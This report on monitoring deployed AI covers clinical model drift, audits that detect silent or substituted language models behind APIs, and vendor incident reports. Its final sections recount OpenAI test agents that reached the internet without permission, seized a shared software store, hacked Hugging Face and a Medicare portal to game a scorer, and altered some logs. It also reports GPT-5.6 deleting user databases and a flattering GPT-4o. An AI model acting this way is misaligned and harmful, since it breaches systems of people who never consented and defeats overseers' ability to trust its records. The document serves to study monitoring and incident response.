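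Lowering all the predictions would correct the probabilities but leave the flags as they are, because the same veterans would still be in the top tenth. The VA could reduce false positives by flagging fewer people, but it would then miss more real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads only to a phone call, a false positive matters little.

The change in event rates also affected a measure that VA managers use, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share was nearly the same in 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%), but the veterans counted as having a visit were a different group by 2020. The proportion of them who neither entered hospital nor died within the 90 days had risen from 61% to 69%, though some of these veterans may still have needed palliative care.

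### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model has no comparable year-by-year record made with a fixed method. Separate studies have evaluated it at different hospitals, and much of the difficulty in following the model over time comes from comparing their results.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company's documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. Among 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. Alerts are most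 useful for such patients, since doctors were already treating many of the others.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made during development. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and its onset. A hospital that wants earlier treatment should still prefer the Michigan figure, because it does not count late alerts.

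*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of this increase came from cancelled operations, which removed healthier patients from the hospitals. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The remaining increase must have come from new or sicker patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some or most of the extra alerts may have been correct. But nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The alerts were designed around bacterial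 sepsis, so they may have been of limited use for patients with a viral disease, even when they correctly identified someone in danger.

### The vendor's figures and outside figures

Epic sells other prediction models, so researchers can check whether the gap found in Michigan is typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering over 2.3 million patients and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

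| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Outside studies found lower performance for every model, but the gaps range from negligible to very large. Some of the difference comes from the choice of patients. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model tested it only on people with cancer, who are harder to rank because most are seriously ill. Those studies found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered over 200,000 people aged 65 or older and found 0.82. That is still well below Epic's 0.89, but the gap is about half as large as the one calculated from the pooled figure.

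The averages are also a poor guide to performance at any particular hospital. In one of the sepsis studies, AUROCs across nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues suspect that studies with poor results are less likely to be published, which would make the pooled figures too favourable. The opposite bias is also plausible, since a finding that contradicts a large vendor makes a more interesting paper.

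A model's PPV can differ between studies even when its AUROC is nearly the same. Two Michigan studies of the first sepsis model used the same alert threshold and found AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.62, but the PPV was 12% in the first and 8% in the second. Sepsis was more common in the first study (6.6% of cases, compared with 4.9%), which explains much of the difference.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals train on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In a 2026 study of this version, Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. To make the sites comparable, they set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

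| Health system | AUROC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | PPV | Visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. About half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct if it had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same sensitivity and specificity.

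Michigan's 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% elsewhere. If those cases count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity drops to about 42%. A hospital could improve on this by getting blood counts done faster, without changing the model.

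The second version is clearly better than the first. Each system ran both versions on the same patients, and the second did better at every site and threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the first version's PPV ranged from 7% to 14%, about half that of the second version. This comparison is much more reliable than comparing the new results with the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 study covered only hospital stays, while the new one also included emergency patients who went home.

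The new model's scores also seem to add more to what doctors already know. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In an earlier study of the first version, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

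False alarms remain a problem. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces the work but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### One model, three definitions of sepsis

A sepsis model's measured performance can depend as much on the definition of sepsis as on the hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, from March to August 2024. They then checked the scores from 198,494 visits against each of three definitions. One was Sepsis-3, which researchers mostly use. The US government uses the other two, SEP-1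 to judge the quality of hospitals and the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis in the population.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC varies by 0.09 between definitions of sepsis, almost as much as it varied between the four health systems. If a hospital switched from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event halfway through a year, its monitoring report would show a serious decline in performance even though the model had not changed. Definitions could also change through revision, since a new version of the Adult Sepsis Event is under consideration. The log should therefore include the version of the definition too, and the hospital should set a new baseline when the definition changes.

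The choice of patients has an even larger effect. Using Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Most of these patients are easy to tell apart from septic patients, so including them raises the overall AUROC. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital concerned mainly with its wards.

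Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC week by week and detected no drift. Their study lasted less than six months, so it provides little evidence about drift over several years.

### Monitoring with full access

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, built the algorithms it monitors, which gives it an advantage over Epic's customers. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 of them, which process more than 10,000 sets of medical images a week. Most outline or measure organs. Mayo's team controls the models and the software that sends images to them, and it can ask scanner operators and radiologists about anything unusual. It receives automatic alerts about technical failures every day, checks usage and image characteristics every week, and reviews each algorithm once a year.

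The team found some of the clearest faults simply by counting how often each algorithm ran. Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain fell to zero because the text label that the scanner attached to its images had changed, and the routing software no longer recognised them. A prostate algorithm also stopped running after a change in the technical infrastructure. The team discovered that another model already did the same job and retired the old one.

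A third fault took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail more often during 2024. When it worked, specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish an image set, compared with 44 minutes when they started from scratch. Each failure looked different to the staff who reported it. After putting a year's cases together, the team saw that most came from a new type of CT scanner. It then found that the cause was the scanner's very large images and thin slices. The algorithm often worked on these for more than an hour before failing, longer than a specialist would have taken by hand. The team stopped sending it such images and developed a new model that could handle them.

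Mayo began this systematic monitoring in 2024. Before that, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists, by which time the radiologists' reports were already late. Cook and colleagues credit the new checks with finding such problems earlier, but give no figures.

The team found these faults using run counts, error records and image data, and did not need the models' weights to do so. A hospital could collect the same kinds of data for a commercial product if the vendor supplied a usable log. Full access mattered more for fixing the faults, since a customer can't build a new version of a vendor's model.

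The examples also concern algorithms that produced no result, which is the easiest kind of failure to count. When an algorithm produces a plausible but wrong outline, Mayo still depends on a person to notice. For three algorithms, Mayo keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected and can measure how far off the originals were. These corrections are a good source of ground truth because specialists make them as part of their normal work.

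### How little of this evidence exists

Published programmes like Mayo's are rare. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development, screened 628 records and found 18 that met its criteria, including Mayo's. Only some monitored a system in live use. The rest were silent trials, tests of monitoring methods, robustness tests or studies of how hospitals organise oversight. The live studies came mainly from radiology and from rich countries.

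Performance did not decline in every study. In one of the 18 studies, researchers followed a model in real time with its outputs hidden from staff and found that its performance stayed stable even as conditions at the hospital changed. In another, performance dropped markedly as soon as a silent trial began. There are too few studies to tell what share of deployed models gets worse, or how quickly.

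El Arab and colleagues found no trial that tested whether monitoring itself helps patients. Observational studies have trouble showing even whether a model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues cite one hospital study in which the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts from Epic's model began. But the study identified patients from billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more of the mild cases. Adding patients likely to survive anyway would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

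Failures that hospitals deal with privately are missing from this literature. El Arab and colleagues did not search vendors' documents, regulators' databases or hospitals' internal reports, where some of these failures may be recorded. Only institutions with access to Epic's customer website can read its descriptions of its models. If a small hospital switched off an alert because nurses had stopped trusting it, people outside the hospital would probably not hear of it.

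The hospitals that publish evaluations are unusual. The evaluations of Epic's second sepsis model by Wong, Dutta, Tuttle and their colleagues cover at most 21 hospitals, mostly in large health systems with their own researchers, while 731 hospitals use the model. Even within this group, sepsis rates, laboratory speed and the best threshold varied widely. A community hospital with no research staff can't assume its results fall within the same range.

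## Language models measured from outside the vendor

A hospital that doubts a published result can check a sepsis model against its own patients, but a company that builds a product on a hosted language model usually has less information to work with. The model runs on the vendor's machines, and the company's software sends it prompts and receives text through an application programming interface (API). The vendor can replace the model, add hidden instructions or quantise it (store its weights as less precise numbers to save memory) without changing the name under which it sells the model. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowledge, so that everything they built on it starts to malfunction.

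### Asking the same questions again

Without access to the model, a customer can only send it prompts and compare the answers over time. The work goes roughly as follows.

1. Write a fixed set of prompts. Some should come from the customer's own work, with known right answers where possible. Others can be simple choices, such as picking a number from 1 to 10, because the answers are cheap to collect and easy to count.

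2. Fix the settings and record them. If the vendor offers a pinned version, a dated release that it undertakes to keep unchanged, ask for that one.

3. Send each prompt many times. Models choose their words partly at random. Even with the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero, answers can vary because other customers' requests slightly affect the calculation.

4. Collect two baseline rounds close together. The difference between them shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

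5. Repeat the prompts at intervals and compare the new answers with the baseline, using a two-sample test like those described earlier.

6. After an alarm, collect fresh answers to confirm it, then use the prompts with known answers to find out whether the change matters.

Suppose half of the baseline answers to the number prompt are 7, and after an update 60% are. The chi-squared test compares each count with the count expected if both rounds came from the same model. With 200 answers per round, there are 100 sevens before the update and 120 after it, so the expected count is 110 sevens and 90 other answers in each round:

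χ² = 2 × 10²/110 + 2 × 10²/90 = 4.04.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

| Answers per round | Sevens before | Sevens after | χ² | Above 3.84? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 1.01 | No |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 4.04 | Barely |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 8.08 | Yes |

Samples rarely match the true shares exactly, so 200 answers would often miss this change. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 answers per round, the same number as for a ten-point fall in the sepsis alert's sensitivity when sensitivity is estimated in both periods. A different model may change the answers much more. If the share of sevens rose from 50% to 80%, about 40 answers per round would give the same chance of detection.

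### Changed behaviour or lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On the task of judging whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version of GPT-4 no longer gave it, and GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, compared with 3% to 7% between two runs of the same version.

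Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the study's test contained only primes, this change in guessing had looked like a large loss of skill. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in pretraining, from its behaviour, which vendors regularly alter with cheaper training afterwards.

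The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites, where always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March version did better than that. The choice of numbers probably explains why Narayanan and Kapoor found otherwise. They left out composites with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the range that Chen and colleagues used have one. The March version could probably recognise many of these easy cases and called most other numbers prime. GPT-4 got worse at the task as the prompt posed it, but this doesn't show that it had lost the ability to work through the steps.

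The coding results show the difference between changed behaviour and lost ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The model had become better at programming, but a product that ran its output directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that either kind of change can break a product. The remedies differ, because a customer can strip out formatting marks or rewrite a prompt but can't restore a lost ability.

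Average scores can also hide changes. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. The developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse at all, and wrote that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

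### Checking a service against the published model

OpenAI had labelled its March and June models as different versions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for differences that vendors had not announced. They chose Meta's Llama models because the weights are public, which let them run the originals themselves and compare the answers with those from companies that sell access to the same models.

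In the main test, the model had to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten answers per fragment from each source. The test compares answers position by position to check whether those from the same source resemble each other more than those from different sources. Across trials with deliberately altered models, such as quantised ones, the median detection rate was 77%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

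In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company. Eleven (35%) differed from Meta's weights at both standard levels of numerical precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from the original about as much as a different model would, but a difference is not necessarily a fault. On programming problems, the team found only a moderate link between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. According to the paper, no company saw the results before publication.

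### Watching for silent changes

An audit that costs under a dollar becomes expensive when repeated every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Gao and colleagues' test hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 a year, compared with $0.14 for the method it proposes. This method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. It then compares the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. On five small models with deliberate changes, many of them tiny, the method had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the older test.

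The team monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed one. To limit false alarms from such frequent testing, the team set a threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. This probably kept false alarms rare and missed small changes, but nobody can measure either without knowing when the models actually changed. The method also works only where the vendor reveals probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors' models.

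*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, describes a way to detect model changes without the probabilities. At zero temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost equally likely, and the answer switches between them. Even a slight change to the model can stop one of the two from appearing. The researchers found such prompts by trying random ones three times each. With five of these prompts, their method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67.

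Each check collects only three answers per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time, so a monitor that reacted to every missing token would raise constant false alarms. On live services, the team counted a change only if the average over the prompts moved and stayed different for at least four days. Eight of 53 endpoints met this condition within 23 days. In one case, Together AI's public change log confirmed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

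### Detecting a substituted model

A seller can also supply the wrong model from the start. Customers who can't use a vendor directly because of its prices or regional restrictions often turn to unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and examined 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test of whether their answers matched those of the advertised model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but about 37% through the resellers. The three services were popular, so these results may not apply to the other 14.

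Asking a model for its name isn't a reliable way to identify it, because the seller can give it hidden instructions to answer with a false one. Quantised copies are even harder to recognise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by quantised copies from text written by the original models, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

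Prompts that ask for a simple choice work better for detecting a complete substitution. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list and collected 50 answers to each. For the four models in their cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was right more than 99.5% of the time. But that average covers 15 substitutes for every honest case, so the test could reach it while wrongly flagging almost 8% of honest endpoints. Harmless changes to settings cause many more false alarms. For example, when the team told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer in lowercase, the test rejected the genuine model in at least 99% of audits.

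*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that better distinguishes model substitutions from small changes in temperature. It flagged 78% of substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between low and high reasoning effort.

A seller can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some answers. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) score how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. They adjust for temperature, which affects all the answers, and then count those that remain very surprising. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 and takes a few minutes of computing, but the auditor needs the advertised model's weights. The table shows how often the test detected two substitutes for one of Alibaba's Qwen models when answers were short.

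| Share of answers substituted | Previous Qwen release | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 76% |
| 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 25% | 73% | 100% |

For longer answers, how often the test detected the previous release depended on who hosted it. At a 25% share, the test caught one host's copy 98% of the time and another's only 7% of the time. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest, based on documentation and a short check. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions, triggered an alarm in at least 79% of audits.

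Mei and colleagues also tried two older tests on short answers, one from Gao and colleagues and the other from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Neither detected a 10% substitution when its threshold allowed for the same legitimate differences in settings. The comparison used adapted versions of both tests and comes from a company promoting its own method, but it shows how much a detection rate can depend on which differences the auditor accepts.

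### What the answers leave unknown

Like tests before release, these checks can miss changes in cases that their prompts don't cover, however often the customer repeats them. The cheapest checks use only the first token of each answer, so they can also miss a change that shortens long answers. Cai and colleagues describe how a seller could recognise a fixed test prompt and send it to the genuine model, while a cheaper model handles everything else. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their test to avoid recognisable query patterns.

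A customer's results also don't show what other customers receive. Miao and colleagues note that a service may route requests according to the prompt, the customer's service tier or the current load. If 1% of requests went to a faulty server, an audit of 250 requests would include only two or three of them, too few to shift the overall distribution noticeably. If the fault affected only another tier, the audit would include none. Zhang and colleagues also point out that passing a check in one period doesn't establish that the service stays the same afterwards.

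Even a clear alarm does not show what caused it. A new model, a quantised copy, an added instruction or a change of hardware can each shift the answers, so the customer has to ask the vendor which it was. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies in June and July 2025, after the earliest of their suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

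## How faults in live AI systems were found

When a vendor doesn't explain why a model's answers changed, an incident report sometimes gives the reason later. These reports are good evidence about monitoring because many include who noticed the fault, how long it took and which records showed the cause. But vendors write most of them and choose which to publish. Several cases from 2026 began in training or testing rather than in a released product, but they are still relevant because the agents acted on real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

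### Faults that users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. It generally did well in tests on prepared cases, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of real users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

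User approval was a poor check on this fault. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and watched usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) adds that many users had reported the flattery before the rollback. Written complaints helped here when the ratings had not, probably because they can describe a fault that nobody has built a measure for.

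Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in the servers that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, from 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other could make a model ignore the most probable next word.

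Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

The company's own evaluations missed the faults, which can easily happen when few requests are affected. At first, the misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If the model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly but only 80% on the wrong servers, overall accuracy falls by just 0.08 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for the sepsis alert, an evaluation would need about 1.1 million questions for an 80% chance of detecting that change. On 31 August, after a routine change in how the servers shared traffic, the misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour. Accuracy would then fall by 1.6 points, and about 2,900 questions would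 be enough.

Some users encountered the fault much more often than average. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a few people got poor answers repeatedly while most saw nothing unusual. The complaints were confusing because users were affected unevenly and because the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

Anthropic also says its evaluations failed partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a programming agent that writes a faulty line may see the program fail and then fix the line. A test that checks only the finished program would record a success, even though the user saw a slower and more erratic assistant.

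Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations with Claude, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When users pressed the feedback button, they reported a problem and also gave the engineers a conversation they could read.

Even with an example to work from, engineers found the third fault hard to reproduce. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

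Users noticed problems first in two further cases in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about a decline in the tool and cancelled subscriptions before the company gave an explanation. Some users said that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. In July, developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental incident database. A missing database is easy to notice, so this case provides little evidence about whether users would notice a subtle fault.

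### Three alarms before the diagnosis

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a cybersecurity test, and there were no customers to report a problem. OpenAI's monitors raised alarms, two of them before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
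- **27 June:** A security tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and found the agents' message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** A second alert followed heavy agent activity that had made a shared software store unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained control of the store. They took it offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
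- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A third alert pointed to unusual account activity inside OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

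The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first automated alert had come two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had full access to the models and their logs, and it employs many people who understand them, so a lack of access or expertise explains little of the delay. The people who investigated the alerts treated them as separate problems, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the importance of the message board.

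On 27 June, staff let the test continue while the cause for concern was still unclear. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning might have made the danger clearer, but it had concentrated on internal programming work, not research runs. OpenAI is now extending this monitoring. Staff are now also expected to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

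Hugging Face detected the intrusion without access to the agents or their reasoning. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The monitoring looked for effects on the company's own systems, so it worked even though nobody there knew which model was involved.

### Rebuilding events from logs

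Hugging Face then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. Staff first tried commercial language models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own computers, and finished the reconstruction in hours. This work would usually take days.

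Investigators could learn from this log what the agents did at Hugging Face, but not why. For that, they needed OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used these records to reconstruct the agents' side of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, combined the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, with a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files.

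OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way contains mostly attackers, so the investigators couldn't use it to work out what share of agents joined the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators could then establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

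The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so they also had to estimate the times. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if they had traced all 100, up to 3% of the relevant messages could still have come from agents outside the data, by the 3/*n* rule. Many transcripts also had small gaps.

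The records showed fairly clearly that the agents had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face is less certain. OpenAI's report describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would do little to stop an agent seeking information about the scorer. METR based its conclusion on the agents' written reasoning, which is more direct evidence of their aim than the files they took but can mislead.

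METR's investigators could not read all this material without help, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. The model missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and had a misleading description. The investigators checked what they could but expect that some errors remain.

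A log is also weaker evidence if the monitored system can alter it. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the transcripts did not come from those logs. METR still could not rule out that the message board had been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained wide access to the company's systems. A deployer that may need its logs as evidence should therefore keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

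### A breach found in old records

OpenAI's stored records also revealed a fault that no alarm had caught. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on documents tabled in parliament.

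The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI's security team to search billions of old training and evaluation runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). By 12 August the team had documented the breach, which had gone unrecognised for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only because the company had kept the records and had a reason to search them.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked this inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email, which was 92 days after the breach and 38 days after OpenAI had documented it.

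OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its email said a review had found no evidence that patients' records were accessed. Services Australia could examine its own portal, but only OpenAI had the agent's transcript, so the agency depended on the company to learn about the breach and what the agent had been trying to do.

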